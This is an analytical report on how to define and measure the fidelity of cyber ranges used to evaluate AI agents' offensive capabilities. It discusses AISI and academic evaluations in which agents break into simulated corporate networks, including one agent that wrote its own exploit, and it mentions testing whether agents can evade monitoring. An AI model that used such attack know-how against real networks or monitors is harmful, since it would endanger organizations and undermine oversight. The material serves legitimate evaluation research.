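# Defining and Measuring the Fidelity of Cyber Ranges

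## What a cyber range is and what fidelity means

A cyber range is a contained network of real or virtual machines on which people or software can practice attack and defense without touching live systems. Universities, armed forces and companies use ranges to train and certify staff and to try out security products. AI developers and government institutes now also use them to evaluate agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools and can act on a network over many steps. The fidelity of a range is how closely it matches the real networks it stands for. Evaluators care about fidelity because they want to judge what an agent could do to a hospital or a shipping firm from what it did to a few dozen disposable machines.

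### What a range contains

Most of a range consists of hosts, which are workstations, servers, and sometimes routers and firewalls. Builders divide the hosts into segments, sub-networks with restricted traffic between them, so that an attacker who controls a receptionist's laptop cannot connect directly to the payroll database. A directory service, usually Microsoft Active Directory, stores the organization's accounts, groups, computers and permissions, and an attacker who controls it can usually log on almost anywhere. The users may be real people, scripts that imitate people, or directory accounts that nobody uses. Defenses run from endpoint protection (software on each machine that detects or blocks malicious activity) to a staffed security team. The range also contains a target for the attacker, such as a customer database or an administrator's account. Some ranges also imitate the internet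 outside the organization; NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the US standards agency, lists simulated traffic and copies of web pages and email services.

The office-network part of CIDeX 2025, a large cyber defense exercise, has 30 Windows workstations, 7 Windows servers, 4 Linux servers and 5 network appliances, according to *AEGIS* (2026), a study of AI tools that plan attacks. It uses Active Directory and has four compartments: public-facing machines, the intranet, ordinary users and administrators. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight smaller ranges of 15 to 23 hosts each out of containers, which are lightweight packages that share one operating system's core. Only 43 of their 156 hosts lie on an attack path, the chain of weaknesses and permissions that leads from the starting point to the attacker's goal. The other 113 are decoys, and Liu and colleagues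 found that AI agents wasted many steps on machines with nothing to exploit.

A range also contains things that an office network does not. *Towards Automated Cyber Range Design* (Ear, Remy and Xu, 2023), a study of 45 range architectures, warns that the sensors operators install to manage and monitor a range leave "foreign artifacts" that can corrupt an experiment. An agent could spend effort on these artifacts or treat them as a sign that the network is a test.

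### Simulated, emulated, overlay and hybrid ranges

In a simulated range, the network is a data structure, often a graph, and an attack is a rule that changes a value in it, such as switching host 7 from "safe" to "compromised". An emulated range boots real operating systems and services, usually on virtual machines. An overlay range runs on top of a working network and uses that network's hardware and links instead of a dedicated laboratory's. Hybrid ranges mix these methods, or mix virtual machines with physical equipment. Mixing is common, at least in testbeds for industrial control systems, the computers that run power plants and waterworks. *Design Considerations for Building Credible Security Testbeds* (Ani, Watson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 41 articles on such testbeds, 22 of which combined methods.

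Simulation is fast, but *COHORT* (2026), a framework for testing defenses against replayed attacks, notes that a simulator cannot reproduce the side effects of a real configuration change because it contains only the transitions its programmers wrote. The same limit applies to attacks by AI agents. In one of Liu and colleagues' ranges, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 attacked a vulnerable message server with a standard exploitation toolkit and failed, but in another attempt it wrote its own exploit and took control of the machine. A simulator would have needed a rule for an exploit that did not yet exist. Evaluators who want to measure what attacks an agent can invent therefore need ranges that run real software.

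### How evaluators run and score an agent

Evaluators give the agent a starting position and a goal. Liu and colleagues start it outside the network. In their least informative setting, the agent receives only the address of an entry point and has to break into that machine before it can reach the others. Many evaluators instead start the agent inside the network, so a high score is no evidence that it could have broken in. Companies also start human testers inside, in what is called an assumed breach simulation. As *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2026) explains, the company accepts that attackers will eventually get in, and runs real hacking operations on its live network to find out what damage they could then do.

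From there the agent chooses its own moves. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), for instance, it gets an entry point and a set of objectives but no attack script. The model writes a command, a program called the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. One turn of this loop is roughly one execution step. A command might scan a segment for open services, try to log in to other machines with a password from a configuration file, or open a tunnel through a captured server into the next segment. Usually the network changes only in response to the agent. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* calls such a range static and compares it with ranges where other AI agents attack or defend at the same time.

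Liu and colleagues gave every agent the same toolkit, mostly from Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testers. They allowed 500 execution steps and two hours per task, and their software reset the range between runs. To score a run, a program checks each host for marker files. A marker in the temporary directory counts as ordinary user access, and tasks that require full control need a marker in the administrator's directory. The agent's claims in its final message do not count without this evidence.

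An agent's results can vary between runs, so evaluators repeat the run and must decide how to combine the attempts. GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's Codex harness, solved 31.7% of these tasks on average over three attempts. If a task counts as solved when any of the three attempts succeeds, the figure is 43.9%. The average is a reasonable estimate of the success rate for one attempt, while the higher figure is closer to what an attacker who keeps trying would achieve. Evaluators must also decide how to score refusals. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, declined on safety grounds to continue in 12 trials, and Liu and colleagues excluded those trials from its score.

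The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "step" in a different sense in its results, to mean a milestone that may take an agent a great many commands. Its range The Last Ones is an attack on a simulated corporate network, which AISI divides into 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for the whole chain. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from spring 2026, reports that the Anthropic model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and the whole chain in 3 of 10 attempts. The limit was 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and scores were still climbing when the agents reached it, so the average might be higher with a higher limit. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished the chain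 in 6 of 10 attempts.

### Two definitions of fidelity

Ear and colleagues define the fidelity of a range as its "degree of exactness" to real-world systems and networks, or how closely the range resembles the company. They propose measuring it by the average ratio of simulation to emulation. If builders simulate 6 of 24 machines and emulate the other 18, the ratio, counting by machine, is 6/18, or about 0.33. If they emulate all 24, the ratio is zero, the best possible value. The measure is crude because the ratio stays zero whether the emulated machines run what offices run today or a random assortment of software from 2009.

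Ani and colleagues define fidelity as the degree of correlation between test predictions and real-world observations. This definition can be applied without examining how the range is built, by comparing what happened in it with what happened outside. In the next sentence, however, they return to resemblance, describing fidelity as the representativeness of the testbed's tools, functions and tasks. They suggest judging this by the construction method, with physical equipment ranked highest and pure software lowest. The two ideas are easy to confuse because one expects a closer copy to predict better.

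A range can closely resemble a real network and still be a poor guide to how an attack on that network would go. Consider an invented range of 16 workstations and 8 servers that represents a particular firm. Its builders carefully copy the firm's software versions, segments and permissions, but they leave out its security team, who watch the alerts and cut off a compromised machine within the hour. In the range, an attacking agent reaches the customer database in 8 of 10 runs. When the firm lets the same agent try the live network from the same starting position, it succeeds in only 1 of 10.

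Now suppose the builders replace the copy with 24 bare containers running toy services, and add a rule that ends the run once the agent's scans and failed logins pass a threshold. They tune the threshold on the firm's records of earlier tests. The agent reaches the toy database in 1 run of 10. The prediction is right even though the range looks nothing like a real firm's network.

Correlation, the word that Ani and colleagues use, is also weaker than agreement. Suppose three agents reach the target in 90%, 60% and 30% of runs in a range, and in 30%, 20% and 10% of runs on live networks. The correlation is perfect and the range ranks the agents correctly, but anyone who reads its percentages as forecasts overstates the agents' success rates on live networks threefold.

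Even if evaluators mainly want prediction, resemblance matters for two reasons. First, real-world observations are scarce. Of the 41 articles that Ani and colleagues reviewed, 17 discussed fidelity, 23 mentioned no evaluation of the testbed, and only one checked its testbed against a real control system. The live comparison in the invented example requires a firm willing to let an AI agent attack it ten times. Second, a range tuned to match past results may not predict new ones. The toy range predicts well for agents that behave like those in the firm's records, but the next agent may get in quietly through a flaw in the real mail server that the toy range lacks. Resemblance gives some reason to expect a prediction to hold in unchecked cases, though how much depends on which features of the range resemble those of the real system. It is therefore clearest to use "fidelity" for resemblance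 and to treat agreement with real-world results as evidence about the validity of the conclusions, which is separate from fidelity.

### Same parts, same behavior

Resemblance itself comes in two kinds. A range has structural fidelity if it has the same parts as the real network, and functional fidelity if it behaves the same way. *BYOT-CPS* (2026), which presents a testbed for the security of connected devices, has both in one definition. It describes fidelity as how closely a testbed reproduces the behavior of the systems under study, and then requires genuine operating systems, firmware and services, which are parts. (It goes on to treat attackers and network layout as further dimensions of fidelity.)

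A real mail server that nobody sends mail through has structural fidelity but very little functional fidelity, because an agent that searches it for passwords finds empty mailboxes. A script that opens attachments and leaves its screen unlocked is structurally unlike an employee, but it may behave enough like one for an agent that sends it a malicious file. Functional fidelity always depends on what someone does to the system. A stand-in that answers a scan just as a real database would has perfect functional fidelity as long as the agent only scans it. Real components are mostly a way to get the right behavior under actions the builders did not foresee. Agents are good at finding such actions, so structural fidelity matters more with them than it might in a classroom.

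### Validity, difficulty and repeatability

Fidelity is a property of the range, while a claim about real networks is valid if results from the range support it. Difficulty is how hard the task is for the agent, and it can change while the network stays the same. Repeatability is whether the same setup gives statistically consistent results when run again, and even a low-fidelity range can be repeatable.

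AISI is explicit about how its ranges differ from well-defended networks. The ranges have no active defenders or defensive tooling, and agents are not penalized for actions that would set off alerts. AISI therefore treats its results as valid evidence that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems once it has network access, but declines to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Failures also need careful interpretation. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, but AISI did not take this as proof of weakness against industrial systems because the model got stuck in the range's ordinary office machines.

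Liu and colleagues show that a range's difficulty can change while its fidelity stays the same. They ran the same eight ranges, with no changes to the machines, but gave more help in the prompt, up to the identifiers of specific vulnerabilities and the places where credentials had leaked. The best agent's score rose from 31.7% to 46.3%. Builders also confuse difficulty with fidelity when they add harder puzzles and call the range more realistic. Many real networks are easy to break into, and a faithful copy of one would be an easy range.

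Repeatability can conflict with fidelity. A simulator with a fixed random seed does the same thing every time, while a range with people using its computers, as in a real office, never does. Even when software resets everything between runs, the agents' own behavior varies. Evaluators therefore report averages over three or ten attempts, and a small difference between two agents in one range may be noise.

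*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review of research methods, rates confidence in carrying results from a testbed over to production systems as "limited" because researchers seldom state their fidelity claims in a form that could be proven false. It asks them to write down which properties of the real environment the testbed reproduces and, especially, which it does not. Calling a testbed "a realistic enterprise network" does neither. An adequate claim about the 24-machine range might be that its workstations run the same operating system versions as the firm's, in the same proportions to within ten percentage points, but that nobody watches its alerts.

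## Stating what the range is for: training people or measuring an agent

The properties of a real network that a range must reproduce depend on how its results will be used. A training range succeeds if the people who practice in it do better on real networks afterwards, while a range for measuring agents succeeds if an agent's results there support a claim about what it would do elsewhere. A departure from reality that helps students learn can therefore invalidate a measurement of an agent.

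### Training and the transfer of skill

Trainers judge a practice device by transfer, which can be measured as the practice on real equipment that the device saves. In a 1973 experiment by Povenmire and Roscoe, student pilots spent 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a simple ground trainer while learning to fly a light aircraft. *The Relationship Between Fidelity and Learning in Aviation Training and Assessment* (Noble, 2002) reports that these groups needed an average of 45.4, 40.3, 38.6 and 37.9 hours in the aircraft, respectively, to pass the final check. The first three hours in the trainer saved about 1.7 flying hours each, the next four about 0.4 each, and the last four less than 0.2 each. These figures are less reliable than they look, because the instructors had no standard lesson plan for the trainer and the averages cover only the 46 of 65 students who passed. Still, the experiment could test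 whether the trainer was worth using without anyone rating how closely it resembled an aircraft.

More realism can make training worse. Hays (1980), in *Simulator Fidelity*, a review for the US Army, cites an Air Force study in which a simulator with a very realistic motion system gave novice pilots too much information and made their training less efficient. Instructors also add things that real equipment lacks, such as immediate feedback and exaggerated cues. Hays concluded that designers should consider training effectiveness first, and fidelity only as a means to it. Hays and Singer developed this work in their 1989 book *Simulation Fidelity in Training System Design*. Hemenway and Duke, in *Integrating Training and Fidelity Requirements in Simulation System Design*, quote the older work's view that the best training may require designers "to depart from realism".

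This literature also distinguishes functional fidelity from physical fidelity, which is how closely a device's parts, look and feel match the real thing. Trainees can learn without much physical fidelity. For example, they learn to guide a needle into a blood vessel by ultrasound on a chicken breast, which, as *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety* (2020) points out, does not remotely look or feel like a human body. Novices need little fidelity of either kind. As they advance, their need for functional fidelity grows faster than their need for physical fidelity, according to *Thoughts on Training Fidelity*, a summary of Hays and Singer by the training company ShadowBox Training.

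Hemenway and Duke show how to turn training tasks into a simulator specification. They break each task into cues and responses, then rate how precisely the simulator must reproduce the equipment on nine dimensions, from 0 (no requirement) to 3 (high). For an antenna console on a US Navy aircraft, they required exact copies of the screen formats, a rough match for the feel of the buttons, and no background noise. A cyber range instructor could do the same. A lesson on reading firewall logs needs the exact log format but not the documents on the staff's laptops.

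The NICE community, a NIST-led network for cybersecurity education and training, took a similar position in its 2023 guide to cyber ranges, advising that less realism can help when a course teaches a single skill. For instance, a student learning to spot password guessing in a log gets through more examples if the log contains little else. The community also declines to score ranges. That is sensible for training, since any single score for realism would place the stripped-down log exercise below a full corporate replica that is worse for that lesson.

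An agent under evaluation is not there to learn, so the teaching reasons for simplifying a range don't apply. Noble similarly argues that cheap, simple simulators suit novice pilots who are learning, while predicting how an expert will fly takes a realistic one. *A Handbook of Flight Simulation Fidelity Requirements for Human Factors Research* (Rehmann, Mitman and Reynolds, 1995), written for the US aviation regulator, describes the goal of a research simulator as drawing out the behavior that would occur in similar circumstances in the real world. It doesn't recommend maximum realism for every study, because isolating one task gives the researcher more control and surplus detail can add unwanted variation to the results. But the more a study isolates the task, the less safely its results can be applied to the real world.

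### Why AISI moved beyond capture-the-flag tasks

AISI began its automated cyber evaluations with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player scores by finding a string of text, the flag, hidden on a vulnerable server. Grading is trivial because a program only has to compare two strings. In a February 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Mahmoud Ghanem explained why the institute was moving on to ranges.

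Most of these challenges test skills on Linux servers only. Their networks are flat, so every machine can reach every other and one scan shows the agent nearly everything. They contain few substantial red herrings, and challenges with good defensive monitoring are very hard to find. Success usually means finding the string, so the score doesn't measure whether the agent could have smuggled the data out or caused some effect beyond the server. Organizers also leave out slow reconnaissance because it bores human players. Ghanem thought the gap between models and people probably mattered most in this kind of work.

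He also looked at existing ranges and found that they were not quite right either. Some suited the reinforcement-learning systems of the early 2020s, which were trained by trial and error. Many others served education, probably the largest market. These often had artificially narrow action spaces because each range existed to demonstrate one vulnerability and contained little that could confuse the player about what to do. That works well for teaching, but an agent that breaks into a lab consisting of one outdated web server has shown that it can exploit a known flaw once someone has directed it there. Evaluators learn almost nothing about whether it would have found that server among two dozen machines.

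AISI chose to run virtual machines, including Windows ones, on its own physical servers. The team could have added firewall rules to its existing container setup, but Ghanem expected hosting other operating systems and realistic monitoring to remain difficult. He also had doubts about software that generates ranges automatically from a stock of weaknesses. In a real company, a document on one machine may describe the layout of another part of the network, and he thought such connections were very hard to produce unless someone designs the whole range together. People who can do that are scarce because they are busy defending real networks.

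The ranges Ghanem described assumed that the attacker already had access, and AISI did not test whether an agent, once inside, could trick employees. Ghanem said evading a monitoring system was probably the first thing he would want to check, but AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 used ranges without active defenders. A builder's intentions are therefore a poor guide to what a range can show, and evaluators have to match their claims to the range as it stands.

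### Four claims and what each demands

Ranking models is the least demanding use, since only the order of the scores has to be right. Researchers who compare driving simulators with real roads call this relative validity, and use absolute validity for cases where the numbers also match. A difference between the range and a real network doesn't affect the ranking if it shifts every agent's score equally, but it can if it favors one agent. Suppose that in a range without responders, a noisy agent that scans everything reaches the target in 60% of runs and a slow, careful one in 40%. If responders who cut off noisy machines would lower those rates to 10% and 35%, the range gives the wrong order. Evaluators also need enough runs. With ten runs each, the gap between 60% and 40% has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so it is weak evidence that either agent is better.

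To track progress over time, evaluators must also keep the machines, tools, token limit and scoring the same. The test must be neither too easy nor too hard to show improvement. AISI's range The Last Ones groups its 32 steps into nine milestones, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes scoring progress by milestone, so a model that never finishes can still show a gain. If the range stays unchanged, however, researchers keep publishing new exploits for its ageing software, and players may post solutions online, as they do for public capture-the-flag challenges. Later models may learn from both and score higher even if they are no better at attacking patched networks. If the builders update the software, new scores are no longer directly comparable with old ones. Evaluators can partly correct for this by running a few of the same models on both versions and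 measuring the difference in scores.

Showing that an agent cannot do something is harder, and here it matters whether each departure from a real network makes the range easier or more difficult. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI, sets out how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. The developer identifies the ways the model could cause harm, derives proxy tasks for them, defines the evaluation settings, and connects the results to the claim. If a range is the proxy task and is easier than real networks in every respect, failure there is good evidence of failure outside. Missing defenders therefore don't weaken the argument, but empty mailboxes, tidy permissions and the absence of employees to deceive do, because they close routes that a real attacker could take.

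The agent also needs a fair chance, including a token limit high enough that raising it would no longer improve its scores. Mythos Preview's scores were still rising at the limit AISI set. A small number of runs is also weak evidence. If an agent fails 10 times out of 10, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because an agent with that rate would fail ten independent attempts about 5% of the time (0.74 to the power of 10). Lowering that upper bound to 3% takes about 100 failures in a row, and the bound still applies only to the range tested.

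Estimating an agent's success rate against real organizations requires absolute validity, so every feature that changes the success rate has to match. Suppose half of all firms have a certain flaw, and an agent succeeds in 80% of attempts where the flaw is present and never where it is absent. Its success rate across firms is 40%. Testing in a single range would give 80% or 0%, depending on whether the range has the flaw, and more runs would not bring either figure closer to 40%. Evaluators need several ranges that vary as the firms do, or one range with features that change between runs. Rehmann and colleagues' warning that researchers should verify simulator results in real operation before drawing definite conclusions also applies fully here.

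Designers of cyber exercises have frameworks such as R-EACTR for deciding what to make realistic, but an evaluator has to start from the claim.

| Claim | Dimensions that must match | Tolerable departures |
|---|---|---|
| One agent is better than another | Those that affect agents differently, such as monitoring, red herrings and the choice of routes | Anything that shifts all scores alike, provided they do not bunch near 0% or 100% |
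| Agents are improving | The same as for ranking, with the range, tools, token limit and scoring held constant | Ageing software, if evaluators also test models on an updated copy |
| An agent cannot do something | Every route, clue and tool that a real attacker could use | Anything that only makes the attack easier, such as missing defenders |
| An agent would succeed in a given share of attempts on real organizations | Everything that changes the success rate, in the proportions found among those organizations | Only departures that tests have shown to leave the rate unchanged |

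### The example range

An invented range, called the example range from here on, has 18 workstations and 6 servers. It has 60 accounts and one directory domain, which is a set of accounts and computers administered together. It represents firms of 50 to 249 staff, commonly called medium-sized. The example range is separate from the invented copy of one firm's network described earlier.

The example range is smaller than the firms it represents. If every employee has a computer, its 18 workstations are 36% of the number in the smallest firm, which has 50 employees, and 7% of the number in the largest, which has 249. The difference may matter little for ranking agents, but it affects a claim of inability in two opposing ways. The agent has fewer machines to search, which makes its task easier, but there are also fewer machines on which somebody might have left an administrator's password, which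 makes it harder. The 60 accounts are plausible for the smallest firm, since some software needs its own login, but far too few for the largest.

Suppose the builders want to estimate how often an agent would succeed against real firms, the most demanding of the four claims. They might write that the agent's success rate in the example range is within ten percentage points of its rate at firms with 50 to 249 staff where nobody watches the alerts. Success would mean taking control of the directory domain, starting with one employee's login and using at most 100 million tokens. Live tests at a sample of such firms could prove the claim wrong.

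## Choosing which dimensions of fidelity to measure

To support their claim about an agent's success rate at medium-sized firms, the builders of the example range need a list of fidelity dimensions, the respects in which a range can match or differ from a real network. Several published frameworks list what a realistic range should contain or how ranges differ from one another. An evaluator can use an entry from these lists only if somebody can calculate the same figure for the range and for a real firm. The number of network segments that can reach the payroll database meets this requirement, but "realistic firewall rules" does not.

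### R-EACTR

*R-EACTR* (Dobson, Podnar and colleagues, 2017) gives the most detailed list of things to make realistic. It sorts every design decision into five segments: environment, adversary, communications, tactics and roles. Dobson and colleagues worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which had run over 125 cyber exercises for more than 8,000 US Defense Department participants since 2011. The participants asked for realism more often than for anything else. After one large exercise, for example, a report noted that some of the tools differed from those that teams use in real operations.

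| Segment | Element | Sub-elements |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Physical | Office space (tables, whiteboards, printers, phones); surroundings (nearby facilities, uniforms, meals) |
| | Virtual | Network (architecture, infrastructure devices, security applications); access (console, remote desktop, logins); configurations (versions, patches, hardening levels) |
| | Psychological | Daily rhythm (schedule, shift turnover, end-of-day reports); pressure (pace, complexity, assessments, feedback from leaders) |
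| Adversary | Threat | Type (nation-state, hacktivist, crime family); complexity (difficulty, obfuscation, deception, noise) |
| | Resources | Financial (purchasing power, bribes, mercenaries); human (insiders, intelligence sources, social engineering); technological (tools, systems, skill) |
| Communications | Internal | Voice (phones, conference calls, face to face); electronic (email, instant messaging, file shares) |
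| | External | Directive (orders, the commander's information needs); collaborative (incidents, threats, requests for information) |
| Tactics | Individual | Specialty (military occupation, certifications, experience); leadership (resource allocation, briefings, priorities) |
| | Collective | Mission (task list, objectives, reports); process (team procedures, regulations, military decision-making) |
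| Roles | Blue (defenders) | Team (captain, host and network specialists, logging, reporting); supporting (service provider, intelligence, headquarters) |
| | White (organizers) | Controlling (injecting events, timekeeping); assessment (observers, assessors, inspectors) |
| | Red (attackers) | Opposing force (military, criminal, political, civilian); its support (technical, financial, logistical) |

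Only 3 of the 26 sub-elements, those in the virtual row, describe the network that the team defends. The other 23 describe people, their surroundings or the fictional conflict. The virtual row includes software versions, patches and hardening levels under configurations. Hardening levels indicate how strictly the administrators have followed the Defense Department's rules for locking down software.

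That balance suits a military exercise. Dobson and colleagues judge realism from the participant's point of view and believe that an exercise feels unrealistic if its designers neglect any of the five segments. Their evidence is that team leaders reported getting more value from the exercises, and participants became more engaged, as the exercises became more realistic. The people who ran the exercises collected this feedback without a comparison group, and it doesn't establish that teams did better on real networks afterwards.

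Dobson and colleagues used the framework for Cyber Forge 11, a September 2016 exercise in which a 21-member US Army team practiced protecting the network of a joint military base. The designers put the team in a familiar conference room on its own post and kept the usual uniforms, meals and weekly physical training. Actors played the team's outside contacts, and on the second day the team had to brief the supposed owner of the network, who also assigned tasks meant to cause stress. The network had Windows 7 and Ubuntu workstations, Windows Server 2008, hundreds of directory accounts, up-to-date patches, simulated logins and email, and commercial firewalls. The attackers sent malicious emails, smuggled in malware on a CD and moved between machines until they compromised the directory domain.

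The description of the network consists almost entirely of names and adjectives. The closest it comes to a measurement is "hundreds" of accounts, and Dobson and colleagues give no figure from a real base for comparison. Windows Server 2008 was eight years old by then, which may have been faithful to an army base, but a reader cannot tell. The list also includes Office 2011, which Microsoft made only for Apple computers, although the workstations ran Windows or Linux. This is presumably a slip for Office 2010, and collecting the inventory from the machines themselves would have prevented it.

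Realism costs money, so Dobson and colleagues weigh the cost and benefit of each detail and stop when the exercise is realistic enough for the training effect they want. Evaluators of agents can apply a similar rule and stop adding a kind of detail once more of it no longer changes the agent's success rate by an amount that matters to the claim. The claim about the example range allows an error of ten points, so a detail that shifts the rate by one point is probably not worth adding, though ten such details with effects in the same direction would add up to the full ten points. Evaluators can learn the size of these effects only by experiment, so they have to start with a broader list of details than they may finally need.

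### Taxonomies of ranges

Most categories in published taxonomies of cyber ranges describe how people build, run and supervise a range, and give little detail about the network inside it. Yamin, Katt and Gkioulos (2019), in *Cyber Ranges and Security Testbeds*, reviewed 100 papers from 2002 to 2018 and arrived at six categories: scenario, monitoring, learning, management, teaming and environment. The environment category comes closest to fidelity. It records whether the range uses simulation, emulation, real hardware or a mixture, and which tools generate traffic and user behavior.

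Only 8 of the 100 papers describe how the builders evaluated their range. Four of these give numbers, all about speed. One team, for instance, needed 42 minutes and 32 seconds to generate a classroom network of three routers, a switch and four PCs. The other four describe tests of functions or security, such as which kinds of attack a testbed for wearable devices can support. None of the eight evaluations, as Yamin and colleagues describe them, compares the range with a working organization's network. Range builders had also given little attention to imitating users. The review's tables of tools contain 53 entries for emulation and four for generating user behavior.

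*A Review of Cyber-Ranges and Test-Beds* (Ukwandu, Ben Farah and colleagues, 2020) tabulates 48 platforms by sector, deployment, teams, testing environment and method (simulation, emulation or overlay), but has no column for fidelity. Readers could try to infer fidelity from the method, since emulation usually copies more of a system than simulation does, but the table gives no method for 21 of the platforms. The review also adds a category called recovery, which includes keeping policies and patches up to date. This is sensible maintenance for a facility, but promptly patching the network that an agent attacks reduces fidelity if the firms the range represents patch weeks late.

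In *A Systematic Review of Cyber Range Taxonomies* (2025), a team at the Technical University of Denmark compared earlier taxonomies, checked them against 206 studies and settled on seven dimensions: scenario, environment, teaming, learning, monitoring, management and technology. The taxonomy has no entry for fidelity. The team removed operating systems from an earlier draft because every host necessarily runs one, and left out anything likely to become obsolete quickly. Both reasons favor including operating systems when measuring fidelity, because an evaluator can record the version on every host and attackers exploit obsolete versions. The team also rejected a dimension for economic effects, partly because researchers had no standard way to measure them.

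The most useful part of the Danish taxonomy is the group of entries under "environment" that cover generating users, traffic, attacks and vulnerabilities, since an agent can run into all of these. But they record only whether a range has such a generator. If the builders of the example range made a copy and put all 60 accounts in the administrators' group, an agent starting with one employee's login would control the directory domain from the first minute. Yet if the original already contained a deliberately added flaw, both ranges would get the same entries in all seven dimensions, except perhaps for the difficulty level.

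### Fidelity as one requirement among many

Ear and colleagues, who proposed the ratio of simulation to emulation, treat fidelity as one of 22 requirements. Many of the others have natural units, such as the number of concurrent users, days of continuous deployment, months of data retention, network delay and annual budget. Their list is therefore easier to fill in with numbers than the taxonomies are. But these numbers again describe the facility, because the list is meant to help an organization choose an architecture by adding up weighted scores. They don't measure how closely the network inside the range resembles a real one.

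Fidelity is one of 14 testbed characteristics in Ani and colleagues' review of industrial testbeds, along with scalability, modularity and cost-effectiveness. Only 4 of the 41 articles mention measurability or the accuracy of measurements. Nineteen of the 41 testbeds covered all four functional areas of an industrial control system (the physical process, the field devices, the communications gateway and the control center). An evaluator can make the same check against a real plant, but it is crude, because a testbed with a single controller counts as covering the field devices whether the plant has three of them or three thousand.

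Ani and colleagues also separate verification, which checks a testbed against its builders' specification, from validation, which checks whether it represents the real system well enough for the intended use. Six articles reported verification, and eight reported comparing the testbed with a published standard or reference model, which the review counts as validation. But a standard describes how engineers ought to build a network, and real networks often depart from it, so a testbed that matches a standard may not resemble a particular real plant. For an office range, the evaluator needs baseline data from real organizations for comparison.

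### A working list for judging agents

The list below includes a dimension only if an agent can encounter it through the commands it issues and an evaluator can calculate the same metric for both the range and a real firm.

| Dimension | Units | How it can change an agent's result |
|---|---|---|
| Topology scale | Number of hosts and segments; share of segment pairs that can exchange traffic | More machines to search and more barriers to cross |
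| Software versions | Share of hosts running each version of each product | Determines which known exploits work |
| Identities and permissions | Accounts per employee; share of ordinary accounts from which a chain of permissions leads to domain control | Determines how much one stolen login is worth |
| Files and credentials | Documents per user; working passwords and keys left in files per 100 hosts | Provides clues, false leads and new logins |
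| Weaknesses | Exploitable flaws per 100 hosts, with planted and natural ones counted separately | Determines how many routes exist |
| User activity | Logins, opened messages and edited files per user per working day | Creates sessions to hijack and people to deceive |
| Change over time | Median days from a patch's release to its installation; accounts created and closed per month | Closes routes during an attack and leaves forgotten accounts behind |
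| Defensive tooling | Share of hosts with endpoint protection; share of attack actions that raise an alert; median minutes from alert to response | Stops the agent or forces it to work slowly |

Three of these dimensions come from the virtual row of R-EACTR: topology scale from its network architecture, software versions from its configurations, and defensive tooling from its security applications. The functional areas that Ani and colleagues count also belong under topology, because an office range should have similar kinds and numbers of machines to the firms it represents. If most of those firms rent their email from a cloud provider, a mail server inside the range gives the agent a target that few of them have. The Danish taxonomy also lists security tools, but mainly as equipment for the participants, whereas in an evaluation they are used against the agent.

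The user activity dimension comes from Yamin and colleagues and from the Danish taxonomy's entry for generating users. In some exercises, a "yellow team" produces legitimate traffic by behaving like ordinary staff. The weaknesses dimension also starts from the Danish taxonomy, but its entry for vulnerability injection covers only planted weaknesses, which builders put in on purpose. R-EACTR's entries for patches and hardening levels are relevant to natural weaknesses, which come with ordinary software or arise from ordinary administration. The units in the table separate planted from natural weaknesses because a range could match the total for real firms even if all its weaknesses were planted.

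Several frameworks include dimensions similar to change over time, but none quite matches it. Yamin and colleagues call a scenario dynamic if something, such as a traffic generator, alters it during the exercise. Ear and colleagues list updateability, the degree of planned updates to the range and its scenarios. Neither covers an account that still works in June although the employee who used it left in March. R-EACTR's entry for patching comes closest, but a range can be fully patched on the day of the test and still lack the half-finished changes that build up over years.

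Identities appear in R-EACTR only as "logins" and in the account details of Cyber Forge 11. The taxonomies' entries for managing roles refer to the instructors and trainees who use the facility. None of the frameworks has an entry for files or credentials. This dimension comes instead from Ghanem's point about documents that describe other parts of a company's network. It probably matters more for agents than for people in a short exercise, since an agent can read several hundred documents in a shared folder, which would bore a person.

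The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Suppose 6 of the 24 machines in the example range each hold one working password in a file, and 24 of the 240 machines at a real firm do. Counting passwords makes the range look harder, because it has a quarter as many. But an agent that searches five machines at random has about an 80% chance of finding at least one password in the range and about a 41% chance at the firm. The rate per 100 hosts is 25 in the range and 10 at the firm, which correctly shows that the range is easier for this agent. For an agent with time to search every machine, the total and what each password opens matter more, so evaluators should record the number of hosts as well as the rate.

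The dimensions also overlap. If a firm is slow to install a patch, the delay appears under change over time, the old version under software versions, and the unpatched flaw under weaknesses. Reporting each dimension separately avoids a problem here, but a weighted total would count the same late patch three times.

### What drops out for agents

Most of R-EACTR's physical and psychological entries, such as table arrangement, uniforms and meals, have no effect on an agent that works through a command line. A shift turnover affects the agent only if it makes the defenders slower to respond. A printer matters only as a networked machine that the agent could attack. Phones would matter if evaluators let the agent call the help desk and ask for a new password.

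Evaluators can leave out staff roles and tactics because these describe how a defending team organizes itself, and only the team's actions, such as blocking an account or disconnecting a machine, affect the agent. The median time from alert to response captures much of the effect of those actions and doesn't require modeling ranks, certifications or briefings. When real people defend the range during the evaluation, however, their behavior becomes part of the result, and defenders with unfamiliar tools and no shift schedule may respond more slowly than they would at work. Evaluators who use human defenders therefore need most of R-EACTR for the defenders' side of the exercise.

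Evaluators can leave out the adversary segment because the agent is the adversary. The segment's technological resources become settings of the evaluation, such as the agent's toolkit, token limit and initial access. Evaluators have to report these settings because the success rate depends on them, but a firm's network has no token limit to compare with the range's. The taxonomies' entries on scoring, tutoring and exercise management also have no counterpart in a firm's network.

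## Choosing the organizations the range stands for and finding data on them

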